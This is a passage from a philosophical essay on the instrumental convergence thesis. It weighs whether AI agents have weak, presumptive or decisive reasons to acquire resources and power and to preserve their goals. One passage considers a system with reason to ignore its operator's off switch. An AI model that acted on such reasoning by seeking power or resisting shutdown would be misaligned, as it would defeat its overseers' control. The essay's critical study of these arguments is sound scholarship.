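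Bostrom also treats some reasons as stronger than others. He denies that the risk of exploitation by a clever bookmaker gives agents any strong general reason to make all their beliefs coherent. Such a bookmaker can offer an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability a set of bets that each look favourable to it and together guarantee a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker has little to lose. By contrast, he says that an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence would place a "very high" instrumental value on improving its mind.

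Technology also takes resources, including those needed to learn to use it and to fit it in with what the agent already has. In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might not develop some technology. The technology may take more resources than it is worth, or it might threaten the agent's own stability. In those cases the agent has a reason to develop it and a stronger reason not to. If the agent foresees no use for the technology, it has no reason to develop it. If it has committed itself not to develop it, the commitment may hold even when the technology would now be convenient, which is closer to one of Raz's exclusionary reasons than to a stronger opposing reason. The pro tanto reading fits the first two cases well but not the case in which the technology would be useless.

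The last goal on Bostrom's list is resource acquisition. Agents that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful may often find the investment "not cost-effective", and the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. He adds that strategic considerations among superintelligences may qualify his examples in important ways that nobody yet fully understands.

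In another footnote, however, Bostrom describes an agent that might never stop acquiring resources, though its only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth much less than the one before. Bostrom thinks the agent would still acquire resources for more checks, so long as this had no relevant downside and no alternative had higher expected utility. Even a very weak reason is enough when nothing opposes it, but the agent ought to stop once the downsides of another check outweigh its value.

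Some of what Bostrom writes doesn't fit the pro tanto reading. In his abstract, he says that agents with a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to. Near the end, he warns that convergent reasons don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence may find ways of acquiring resources that would not occur to us. But he still thinks we can predict that it would pursue resources. The pro tanto reading therefore fits the reasons he argues for but omits part of what he predicts from them.

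Others have put the point more cautiously. Joseph Carlsmith writes, in a passage quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that an agent with problematic objectives will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *Philosophy of AI*, allow that AIs may desire power without desiring it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare such AIs to states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may also care at least modestly about their people.

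### The argument in premise form

Bostrom did not lay out his argument step by step. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs it for one dangerous aim, extreme levels of physical resources. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to go after extreme levels of resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
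2. For almost any goals that such an agent might have, going after extreme levels of resources promotes them.
3. So almost any such agent, whatever its goals, has an instrumental reason to go after extreme levels of resources.

The first premise applies a view about instrumental reasons that nearly every philosopher accepts. For instance, you have no instrumental reason to put up your umbrella if it is full of holes or if you want to get wet. To show how agents with different goals could share a reason, Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Everyone would have a reason to press it, whatever they wanted. The second premise is that pursuing resources is rather like pressing the button. The example of energy makes this plausible, because an agent that can't use more energy directly can sell it and buy something it can use.

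The argument is valid, but Sharadin disputes its second premise. The conclusion is that a reason exists, but it doesn't specify the reason's weight, because an act can promote a goal by any amount. Bostrom writes of increasing "the chances", which suggests that an act promotes a goal when it makes success more probable than it would be on some baseline, and an increase of one in a million is still an increase. Sharadin notes that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on any claim about weight, and suspects that the reasons would be very weak.

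In another of his examples, Artie wants tenure. He has a 95% chance of getting it if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He has most reason to publish regularly. He also has some reason to publish sporadically, since that would give him a good chance, but acting on that reason would be a mistake because he could do better. Likewise, the conclusion about resources could be true of an agent that always had a better option than acquiring them.

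The first premise is a problem for the pro tanto reading because it concerns the overall effect of an act. When 20% of attempts to get extra computing power fail, trying for the power doesn't promote delivery of the agent's report compared with starting work now. By this premise, then, the agent seems to have no reason to try, even though the possible gain still weighs 0.056 in favour of trying.

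One way to recognise the agent's reason to try for the power is to compare each act, trying for the power and starting work, with doing nothing, in which case the agent would never deliver the report. Both acts then promote delivery, so the agent has a reason to try for the power and a stronger reason to start work. Another way is to identify the agent's reason with the possible gain from trying instead of with the overall effect of trying. Either works for the pro tanto reading, but the choice of comparison matters more than it appears to here, because Sharadin's objection to the second premise depends on it.

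### Having a thing and going after it

Sharadin's premises are about *pursuing* resources, whereas Bostrom's official formulation starts from the benefits of *attaining* them. Because of this difference, two other philosophers have split Bostrom's formulation in two.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. He calls the claim that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be valuable to Sia the *convergent instrumental value thesis*, and the claim that it will probably be rational for her to pursue them the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money and he might fail anyway. The first thesis is easier to defend, but only the second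 bears on how Sia will behave. Gallow complains that people conflate the two when they argue that Sia "will be incentivised" to achieve something, which could mean either that success would be good for her or that it would be rational for her to try.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar division. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. His first claim is close to Gallow's first. His second is about what agents will probably do, whereas Gallow's is about what it would be rational for them to do, so one could be true and the other false for agents that are not very rational.

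Thorstad's illustration also differs from Gallow's. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, by contrast, stays out of the race for a billion because of what he would have to give up. In both cases the usefulness of the money is a real reason, but other considerations outweigh it.

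The pro tanto reading falls between the two halves of either division. Being given the extra computing power would raise the report-writing agent's chance of success by 0.07, so having the power is worth that much to the agent, however hard it is to get. Its reason to try to get the power is weaker, because the attempt may fail. If the risk is high enough, the agent ought to start work instead.

The first half of the division is therefore almost enough for a pro tanto reason to pursue the thing, but the agent must also be able to do something that might succeed. If every attempt to get the computing power were bound to fail, having it would still be worth 0.07, but the agent would have no reason to try. Bostrom mentions an agent that starts so late that its competitors have already secured all the resources within reach. More matter and energy might be very useful to that agent, but it may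 have no opportunity to acquire any.

Several recent definitions keep only the claim that certain subgoals are useful and leave out the prediction that agents will pursue them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini define the thesis as the claim that certain subgoals are "useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". They write "wide variety" because resources don't help much with a goal such as doing nothing. In a separate sentence, they say the thesis supports the idea that we "might expect" advanced systems to pursue these subgoals. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, describes goals that are "instrumentally useful for a wide range of final goals". Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad also quotes, describe goals that are "instrumentally useful for achieving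 almost any final goal".

Writers who use these definitions may still expect a lot of the thesis. Dung's abstract moves directly from the claim that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals to the claim that misaligned AI "will try to disempower humanity". The definitions fit the pro tanto reading much better than Dung's use of the thesis does. Whether something's usefulness can support a prediction that an AI will pursue it is a separate question.

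### Birthday candles and free information

Gallow doubts that the modest claim is worth making. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is valuable whatever your ends are, but only by definition. Gallow says that cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are valuable in the same sense, yet nobody concludes from this that superintelligent robots will carry candles or dance.

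If we define power as having more options, the claim is no longer trivial, but it may be false. More options take longer to think through, and people who have fewer may resent you for having them.

He raises this worry about the value of having power, but it applies to pro tanto reasons too. If a reason can be arbitrarily weak, almost anything that could be useful for something gives some agent a reason to pursue it, and it is unclear what we learn from the claim that resources give agents a reason to pursue them.

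Tarsney quotes the passage about power and answers it with a formal result. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries available there. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, and the agent's plan determines which lottery it gets. Suppose that one position offers every lottery that a second offers, and also lets the agent, starting from any of those lotteries, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that maximises expected utility, and prefers some outcomes to others, will then do strictly better in the first position, because it can take the best lottery available in the second and shift some probability towards an outcome it likes more.

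Such an agent would therefore accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position. By the same kind of calculation, the report-writing agent would accept a failure rate below about 12.3%. As Gallow says, an agent that cares only about proving theorems has nothing to lose by accepting a free birthday candle, but it would run no risk to get one if candles make no difference to proofs. So having a thing can be harmless even though the agent has no reason to get it. A reason to get something has positive weight if the agent would accept some disadvantage, however small, to get it.

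Tarsney also argues that the result covers several of the aims on the usual lists. An agent that has been destroyed can do nothing further, so only one lottery remains. If it survives, it could presumably still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it could usually get others too. An agent that acquires free information can still act as it would have without it, so its options never shrink. Tarsney notes the connection with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The theorem is informative even though information is almost never free.

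This is a good reply to the charge that the claim is empty, but it relies on a relation between options that Tarsney grants will rarely if ever hold in practice. Most choices open up some possibilities and close off others. He also calls the application to resources a bit more tenuous than the others, because the assumption that money or energy helps with every end is somewhat idealised. He concludes only that the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth".

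Another reply is that philosophers have long found uses for weak claims about what almost everyone has reason to do. Sharadin gives several examples. On a common interpretation, Kant argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have a reason to want a world in which people sometimes help one another. John Rawls argued for his principles of justice by relying on "primary goods", which people would want whatever their conception of a good life. Mark Schroeder, who thinks that all practical reasons depend on what people want, explained how everybody could share some moral reasons by suggesting that some acts might promote people's goals whatever those goals were.

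The claim that a reason exists is an advance for Schroeder, because his view had cast doubt on whether such reasons exist. It is also an advance for Bostrom, up to a point, because on the pro tanto reading we can say something general about an agent's reasons even if it could want anything at all. But Rawls also needed the reason to be strong. His imagined negotiators choose principles of justice largely because of their interest in primary goods, and a faint interest would not settle the choice. Forecasting what an agent will do is more like Rawls's problem than Schroeder's, because it too depends on how strong the agent's reasons are.

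Knowing that a reason exists can still be useful to someone who has to live with the agent. If only the risk of failure keeps an agent from seeking extra computing power, a lower risk can change what it ought to do even if its goals stay the same. Similarly, Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing the bank, but someone who wanted the money as much and lacked those values might well rob it if the police were away. So the modest thesis gives us reason to find out what is holding an agent back and how long that will last, even though it doesn't specify how much any reason weighs.

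But the reasoning that gives almost every agent a reason to acquire resources also gives it reasons not to. Acquiring resources usually takes time and effort, and it sometimes starts a conflict with whoever holds them now. Saving time and effort promotes almost any goal, and so does avoiding conflict. These reasons are as convergent as the ones on Bostrom's list, so stating the thesis without them gives a one-sided picture even if every reason mentioned is genuine.

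## Second reading: a reason that only appears to hold

Calling the reason to acquire resources "prima facie" can mean that the agent only appears to have this reason, because acquiring resources would do nothing for its goals. It can also mean that we should presume an agent has the reason until we learn something about that agent which shows otherwise. When Ruth misremembers promising to visit, she only appears to have a reason to visit. A neighbour who hears her mention the promise and takes her word for it is relying on a presumption, and usually a sensible one.

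When an appearance is mistaken, the agent lacks a reason it seemed to have. A presumption concerns our evidence about the agent's reasons. Suppose a warehouse holds ten machines, nine of which have goals that more energy would serve, and you can't tell which is the exception. You should be 90% confident that the machine in front of you has a reason to get more energy. But if it is the exception, it has no reason to get more energy, not even a weak one. And if it is one of the other nine, its reason may be so slight that any inconvenience would outweigh it, however confident you are that the reason exists.

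The presumption is weaker if the appearance is often mistaken. If having more resources would help with very few goals, we would not be justified in presuming that an unfamiliar agent has a reason to seek more resources.

### Choosing a baseline

Sharadin thinks that the appearance is mistaken for a great many goals. His target is the premise that going after extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, and his case turns on what "promotes" means. On the probabilistic account that Bostrom's wording suggests, doing φ promotes a goal G if

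pr(G | the agent does φ) > B,

where B is the baseline probability of success. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what B is. Sharadin tries three proposals on Artie, the academic who wants tenure, and each goes wrong somewhere.

Mark Schroeder suggested using the probability of success if the agent does nothing as the baseline, so that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than that. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and is certain to get it as long as he does nothing, because any attempt to follow up would get him rejected. Doing nothing is then the only way for him to promote his goal. But doing nothing can't raise the probability of success above this baseline, so on Schroeder's suggestion it never promotes anything.

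Stephen Finlay suggested using the probability of success if the agent doesn't do the act as the baseline. Suppose Artie will get the job if he emails the department chair or the dean, but not if he emails the president of the college, and that he will email the dean if he doesn't email the chair. Emailing the chair then guarantees him the job, but it makes success no more likely than not emailing the chair.

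The remaining proposal for the baseline is the probability of success just before the act. Artie has the job and is deciding how often to publish. He is conscientious, so there is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, a 10% chance that he will do so sporadically and a 2% chance that he will never publish. Weighting his chance of tenure on each plan by these figures, his overall chance before he decides is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91.1%. Deciding to publish sporadically lowers it to 75%, so on this baseline that plan works against his getting tenure. Sharadin finds this absurd, because publishing sporadically still helps Artie somewhat, even though it isn't his best plan.

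The remedy, which Sharadin worked out with Dellsén in 2019, is to stop looking for a single baseline and always compare the act with a particular alternative. Doing φ *rather than* ψ promotes G if

pr(G | the agent does φ) > pr(G | the agent does ψ).

This makes promotion contrastive, along with the reasons that depend on it. Emailing the chair promotes Artie's goal compared with emailing the president, but not compared with emailing the dean. Likewise, publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. When people say simply that an act promotes a goal, they rely on context to supply the alternative.

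The same applies to the agent whose only goal is to deliver a report. If 20% of attempts to get extra computing power fail, then trying to get it rather than doing nothing promotes delivery, because it raises the chance of delivery from 0 to 0.856. Trying rather than starting work now doesn't promote delivery, because starting now gives a chance of 0.90. On Sharadin's account, there is no further question of whether trying promotes delivery independently of any alternative.

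### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin shows what this does to the convergence argument with the example of a man called Brett. Sharadin says that Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever he wants, because eating people rather than poison would promote almost any goal he might have. This is true unless Brett wants to die, but it should worry us only if we expect him to have nothing to eat except people and poison. The argument seemed alarming because its conclusion left out "rather than poison".

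The claim that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources also omits the alternative, and Sharadin considers two ways to supply it.

Acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none at all very plausibly promotes almost any goal. But an agent with this reason is dangerous only if those are its only two options, which will rarely be the case. Sharadin adds that we could make such situations rarer still by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. His point is that if a basic income could remove the danger, the argument never showed a danger that arises whatever agents want and in a wide range of situations. He isn't proposing a basic income as a safety policy.

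A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate levels of resources would be alarming, at least if moderate levels are compatible with human safety and extreme ones are not. But Sharadin thinks that many goals give no such reason. If his goal is to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. And if an agent's goal is to belong to the middle class, acquiring extreme wealth would defeat it. So the claim is true of almost all goals only in its harmless version.

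On this argument, the reason to acquire extreme resources is only apparent. There is a reason to acquire a lot rather than nothing, and we mistake it for a reason to acquire a lot rather than enough.

### Goals that more resources always serve

Bostrom worries about goals like calculating the decimals of pi, not gum or middle-class respectability. There is always another digit to find, and more computers would find it sooner. Sharadin calls such goals open-ended and has two replies.

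Sharadin first supposes, for the sake of argument, that acquiring extreme resources does promote open-ended goals. An agent with such a goal would then be frightening. But a conclusion about superintelligent agents in general would also require that most of them will have open-ended goals, and he finds no defence of that claim in Bostrom. This objection seems right, but it still allows a conclusion about every agent with an open-ended goal, which would be enough to worry anyone about to build one.

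His other reply is that even for open-ended goals, *pursuing* extreme resources may not be better than pursuing moderate ones. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder and has its own ways of failing, some of them more devastating than any way of failing to get a moderate amount.

This objection differs from the one about gum. The gum buyer would have no use for the extra money even if someone sent it to them. The agent calculating pi would have a use for the extra computers, but the risk counts against trying to get them. The agent with the report to deliver is in the same position when 20% of attempts to get computing power fail. The contrastive account implies that it has no reason to try rather than start work, while a weighing account implies that it has a reason to try, which is outweighed. The two accounts agree about what the agent ought to do, but only the weighing account distinguishes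 a missing reason from an outweighed one. The gum case is the only one in which the apparent reason clearly doesn't exist.

Treating "moderate" and "extreme" as options in a single choice also creates a difficulty. An agent calculating pi might sensibly choose a moderate amount today, because trying to take everything would be risky. Tomorrow it can choose between keeping that amount and getting a little more. If getting more is easy and safe, it has a reason to do so, and it may have the same choice the day after. None of these choices is between moderate and extreme levels, yet a long enough run of them ends at an extreme level. The process stops if getting more becomes harder or riskier, or if the opportunities run out, but the basic income doesn't stop it, since this agent always has a use for more than it has been given.

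Even an easy goal can give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources if the agent is unsure whether it has succeeded. Bostrom's agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips went on acquiring resources in order to count the paperclips again. Similarly, the gum buyer could have his gum tested in case it was counterfeit, and then have the laboratory audited. Each step would raise the probability that he had bought a stick of gum, perhaps by one part in a million, and on a probabilistic account that is enough for promotion. The phrase "right now" protects Sharadin's example from this problem. A person who has to succeed immediately has no time to get rich first, and nothing he does afterwards can make the purchase any earlier. Without the deadline, an agent would have a reason to continue unless it was certain of success or content with a good enough chance of it.

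The goal of being middle-class is a stronger counterexample, because acquiring many resources would defeat it. If an agent with this goal gathered many resources to check that it was middle-class, it would no longer be middle-class.

Sharadin could reasonably answer that a reason worth one part in a million is hardly a reason to be afraid. But a very weak reason is still a reason, so this answer accepts the pro tanto reading and assigns the reason a small weight. His argument shows that the reason only appears to hold when a goal has a deadline that resources can't help meet or a ceiling that they would exceed. For other goals, it shows that the reason may be slight or that the risks of pursuing resources may outweigh it.

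### Matching the world to the goal

Some philosophers think an act can promote a goal without making success more probable. One example is the goal of achieving nothing. Nobody can achieve it, because that would be achieving something, so no act raises its probability above zero. Still, an agent with that goal seems to get closer to it by passing up a chance to achieve something else.

On a *fit-based* account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal's content more closely. If Sia, Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99% of the grains fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. Counting each grain therefore promotes her goal.

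Sharadin argues that on this account acquiring resources promotes hardly any goals, because having more resources doesn't change how well the world fits a goal unless the goal is partly about resources. If Sia has counted no sand, the world fits her goal no better when she owns a great deal of energy than when she owns very little. Someone with a million dollars who wants a stick of gum gets no closer to having it by acquiring another dollar.

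This does follow from the account, but the same is true of nearly every preparation. You have a reason to buy a train ticket to Edinburgh because it makes you more likely to get there, even though buying it doesn't make the world resemble one in which you are there. An account that left out preparations would leave out most instrumental reasons, and Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of fit usually combine it with probability in some way. He replies that bringing back probability also brings back the problem of the baseline, and with it the contrastive argument. The fit-based account therefore adds little to the case against the convergence thesis, because anyone persuaded by the contrastive argument doesn't need it, and anyone else can say that resources are valuable as preparation.

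### Giving up a goal

The reason to preserve final goals, another item on Bostrom's list, faces a separate objection. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes how this reason would arise in a machine that makes paperclips and begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine would judge this by which choice leads to more paperclips, and that is usually keeping its current goal.

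An agent can sometimes serve its goal better by giving it up. The same paper describes a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, on terms under which obeying might lead to more paperclips. Gallow gives a simpler case, in which Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. If she presses the right button every time, she keeps her present goal but never achieves it. If she presses the left button, her goal changes, she presses the right button, her goal changes back, and she ends up pressing the left button every other time. Gallow concludes that Sia has no instrumental reason to preserve her goal, because changing it is the best means of achieving it.

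Bostrom allows exceptions of this kind. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a much more general objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it has to apply to agents that could want anything. They argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

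In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "preserve goal" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the first day she is painting, so she is taking the means to her goal. On the second day she isn't painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. She doesn't seem to make a mistake about means at any time.

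The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, she knows that it won't be unless she goes on wanting it, and she skips a necessary step. The paper calls this the delay objection. It accepts that it is normally irrational to arrange now to lack a means you will need later, but makes an exception where the means is the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it when it goes unachieved. When the wall is left unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of making it blue.

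One critic answers that means-irrationality consists in failing to take the means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it. This seems correct. Someone who wants to catch a train and leaves home in good time isn't irrational if a landslide makes them miss it. Someone who deliberately stays in bed is irrational, even if they catch the train because it is three hours late. If we judge people by what they do about their goals at the time, it doesn't matter when the failure comes, and Marian's decision on the first day looks like a mistake.

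Other critics suspect that the argument assumes an unusual kind of goal. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day, but could decide today to switch its goal to cakes and make ten of those tomorrow instead. Whether it has a reason to keep its current goal depends on how it scores the two days.

| What the machine counts | If it keeps its goal | If it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
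| Paperclips made today only | 10 | 10 |
| Each day's output, if it is what the machine wants on that day | 20 | 20 |

Only a machine that counts in the first way, judging future outcomes by its current goal, has a reason to keep that goal. But the other two ways of counting are peculiar. A machine that cares only about today has no reason to prepare for tomorrow. A machine that counts whatever it happens to want at the time would do best to give itself the easiest goal it could find. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible counts in the first way, because its current goal already includes tomorrow's paperclips.

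Southan denies assuming either of these. He claims only that abandoning a goal leaves the agent with no unsatisfied wants, not that it satisfies the agent. He thinks shortsightedness is irrelevant and the real disagreement is about what it is to have a goal, which he defines as having an end that one intends to bring about. Some critics think a goal must be more like a desire, so an agent that doesn't care whether something ever happens doesn't have it as a goal. On that view, an agent that has a goal is already bothered by the prospect of giving it up. On Southan's definition it needn't be, though it is hard to see how someone could intend the wall to be blue and be indifferent to a step needed to make it blue.

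The wide-scope view of rationality helps his position. On this view, the requirement to take the means to one's ends is only a requirement of coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, an incoherent agent can meet it by intending the means, dropping the end, or abandoning the belief that the means is necessary. Dropping the end therefore satisfies the requirement just as intending the means does. Critics reply that the three ways are not equally rational. Someone who stops believing that the exam requires study, because studying is dull, seems less rational than someone who decides not to take the exam.

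Even if the wide-scope view is right and an agent breaks no requirement by dropping a goal, the agent may still have had a reason to keep it. Southan says that preserving a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually rational, and he denies only that abandoning it is *ir*rational. In terms of weights, the usefulness of keeping a goal would then have some justifying weight but no requiring weight, like the soldier's own life in the grenade example. So the timing problem, if it works, removes the requirement but leaves the reason. If the delay objection works, the requirement survives too, at least where nothing outweighs the reason. Gallow judges future choices by Sia's current desires and finds that rationality favours preserving those desires.

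Another critic of the paper gave a different argument for expecting machines to protect their goals. The critic argued that people tend to care now about whether the future will go well by their present values, that current AI systems seem to be somewhat like that, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that are not. Southan found this plausible, but he pointed out that the convergence thesis was supposed to cover agents utterly unlike any we know. The critic's argument is about the agents people are likely to build, and it supports a presumption that they will protect their goals.

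### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

Omohundro's account of AI drives is the natural source for reading the thesis as a presumption. He defined basic drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a phrase Bostrom quotes. The "unless" makes this a default, like the rule that birds fly. On his account, we should expect an AI system to have these tendencies if nobody has acted to counteract them.

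Read strictly, the definition describes how systems behave, not what they have reason to do. It is also ambiguous about what counteracting a tendency achieves. One way to counteract an AI system's tendency to acquire energy is to give it a strong aversion to taking what belongs to others. The system still has a reason to acquire energy, but the aversion outweighs it, as a brake holds a car on a slope without making the slope less steep. Another way is to give the system a goal for which more energy is no use. It then has no reason to acquire more, just as a car on level ground has no tendency to roll.

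Gallow's examples show that the second case can arise without anyone counteracting anything. Suppose that Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She doesn't need to improve her mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and Gallow says that it would be irrational for her to try, because you would wait longer for your milk. Or suppose that her only goal is to end her own existence, and she can do so straight away. Then it would not be rational for her to preserve herself, because her goal never gave her a reason to.

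Both examples rebut the presumption, but in different ways. Even if staying alive had no drawbacks or risks, the Sia who wants to end her existence would have no reason to stay alive, because her goal rules out her survival. However, if she could carry out her plan only tomorrow, and wanted to do it herself, she would have a reason to survive the night.

The milk case is more complicated. Suppose that the trip takes 20 minutes on foot and 12 by scooter. If Sia needed 15 minutes to get a scooter, the milk would arrive after 27 minutes, so she ought to walk. If she needed only two minutes, it would arrive after 14, so she ought to get the scooter. The time a scooter would save counts in favour of getting one in both cases, but the delay outweighs it in the first. A power station would not speed up the trip even if she could have one immediately. Learning that she only wants to fetch the milk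 therefore removes her reason to acquire a power station, but she still has a reason to acquire a scooter, even when the delay outweighs it.

The presumption is most useful when we know little about an agent, since further information can rebut it. Bostrom presents convergent reasons in this way, as a means of predicting what a superintelligence will do when we know virtually nothing about its final goals. He lists two other means. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and if it was copied from a human mind, it may have inherited human motives. In either case we should look at what the actual goals require before relying on what most goals would. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, but he thinks it fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely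 to want to perform it. Training an agent to run errands against the clock, like the milk-fetcher, would weaken the presumption, while training it to make as much money as possible would strengthen it.

Given the presumption, anyone who claims that a particular system lacks the reason has to point to something in its goals or situation that makes survival useless to it. Saying that nobody gave the system a desire to survive isn't enough, because the argument never relied on one.

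They also have to look at all of its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Suppose a system wants to deliver a report and also wants to comply when its operator switches it off. Ignoring the switch would promote the first goal and frustrate the second. By Sharadin's principle, an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes *one* of its goals, so this system has a reason to keep running and a reason not to. If we ask only what serves the set as a whole, and complying matters more, we miss the reason to keep running. Considering goals one at a time is more useful because, if later training weakened the system's wish to comply, it would already have a reason to keep running, whereas the milk-fetcher would still have no use for a power station.

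## Third reading: a verdict that holds for most goals

On the strongest reading, for most goals, an agent with that goal *ought*, judged by that goal and all things considered, to acquire resources or power. Such an agent would be making a mistake about how to get what it wants if it left the resources alone.

### The best strategy for most goals

Bostrom predicts in his abstract that agents "will pursue" similar intermediate goals, which fits this reading much better than the pro tanto one. If the reason to acquire resources is decisive, the prediction follows once we assume that the agent sees what it ought to do and does it.

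A more explicit version comes from *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the now-defunct online encyclopedia Arbital that survives on GreaterWrong. The definition divides all the strategies an agent could follow into two classes, such as those that involve acquiring more matter and energy and those that don't. Acquiring matter and energy is convergent if the best strategy for the great majority of goals involves it. The suggested standard is "at least 90% of the utility functions", where a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goals.

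To pass this test, a strategy must be better than its alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. If you badly want to be in San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home, but you could also buy a ticket for $400. The $20,000 ticket would serve every goal that requires being in San Francisco, yet it is the best choice for hardly any goal. A narrow strategy such as mining with pickaxes is likely to have a better alternative too. "Acquire resources" is supposed to avoid this problem because it is so general. It is hard to think of a way to make as many paperclips as possible without acquiring more resources.

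The entry also gives a sufficient condition for the extreme case, in which an agent ought to use every joule of energy it can reach. The condition is that for any plan that leaves some energy unused, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. A plan's expected utility already reflects the trouble and danger of getting the extra joule, so the condition concerns all-things-considered verdicts. Some agents don't meet it, such as one with a limited task and an aversion to side effects.

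The entry's list of unfinished tasks gives some evidence against this reading. It includes a reminder to "distinguish that the proposition is convergent pressure, not convergent decision". Pressure sounds like a pro tanto reason, so the author may not have wanted to insist on verdicts. But the 90% standard counts best strategies, and identifying the best strategy requires weighing all the considerations.

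### Three goals and one verdict

Suppose three agents have one goal each. The first wants to deliver the report, the second to prove a theorem, and the third to translate a letter. Each can start work now or first try to get extra computing power. As before, 20% of these attempts fail, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with a 0.40 chance of achieving its goal.

| Goal | Chance if the agent starts now | Chance with extra computing power | Chance if it tries for the power first | What it ought to do |
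|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the report | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.856 | Start now |
| Prove the theorem | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.840 | Try first |
| Translate the letter | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.784 | Start now |

For the theorem, trying first gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.84, which is far better than 0.50. For the letter, it gives 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.784, which is worse than 0.85.

All three agents have a pro tanto reason to get the computing power, because it would improve their chances. Only the agent with the theorem to prove has a decisive one. So most of these goals give some reason to seek computing power, but most do not give a decisive reason. Every decisive reason is also a pro tanto reason, but showing that most goals give a pro tanto reason does not show that most give a decisive one, however many goals one surveys.

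The number of decisive reasons also depends on how risky the attempt is. The agent with the letter ought to try first only if fewer than 6.25% of attempts fail. The limit is about 12.3% for the agent with the report and about 82% for the agent with the theorem. So all three agents ought to try first if the failure rate is 5%, two if it is 10%, one if it is 20%, and none if it is 85%. The goals and the benefit of having the computing power are the same in each case. A claim that most goals support a verdict therefore has to specify the situations it covers.

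People sometimes respond that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with so little downside that the distinction would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the downsides are small means assuming something about its desires. This is a good reply about downsides such as lost time, which some agents might mind a great deal, but it is less convincing about failure. An agent that is better at getting computing power will fail less often whatever it wants, and cutting the failure rate from 20% to 5% would change the verdict for both the report and the letter.

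### Counting goals by rearranging rewards

Three hand-picked goals can't show what is true of most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and Thorstad gives a simplified version of their mathematics.

In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and at each step collects the fixed reward of the state it is in. Each step of delay discounts a reward by a factor γ (gamma) of less than 1. A policy is a rule for where to go from each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the greatest total of discounted rewards. By its own goals, the agent therefore ought to follow the optimal policy.

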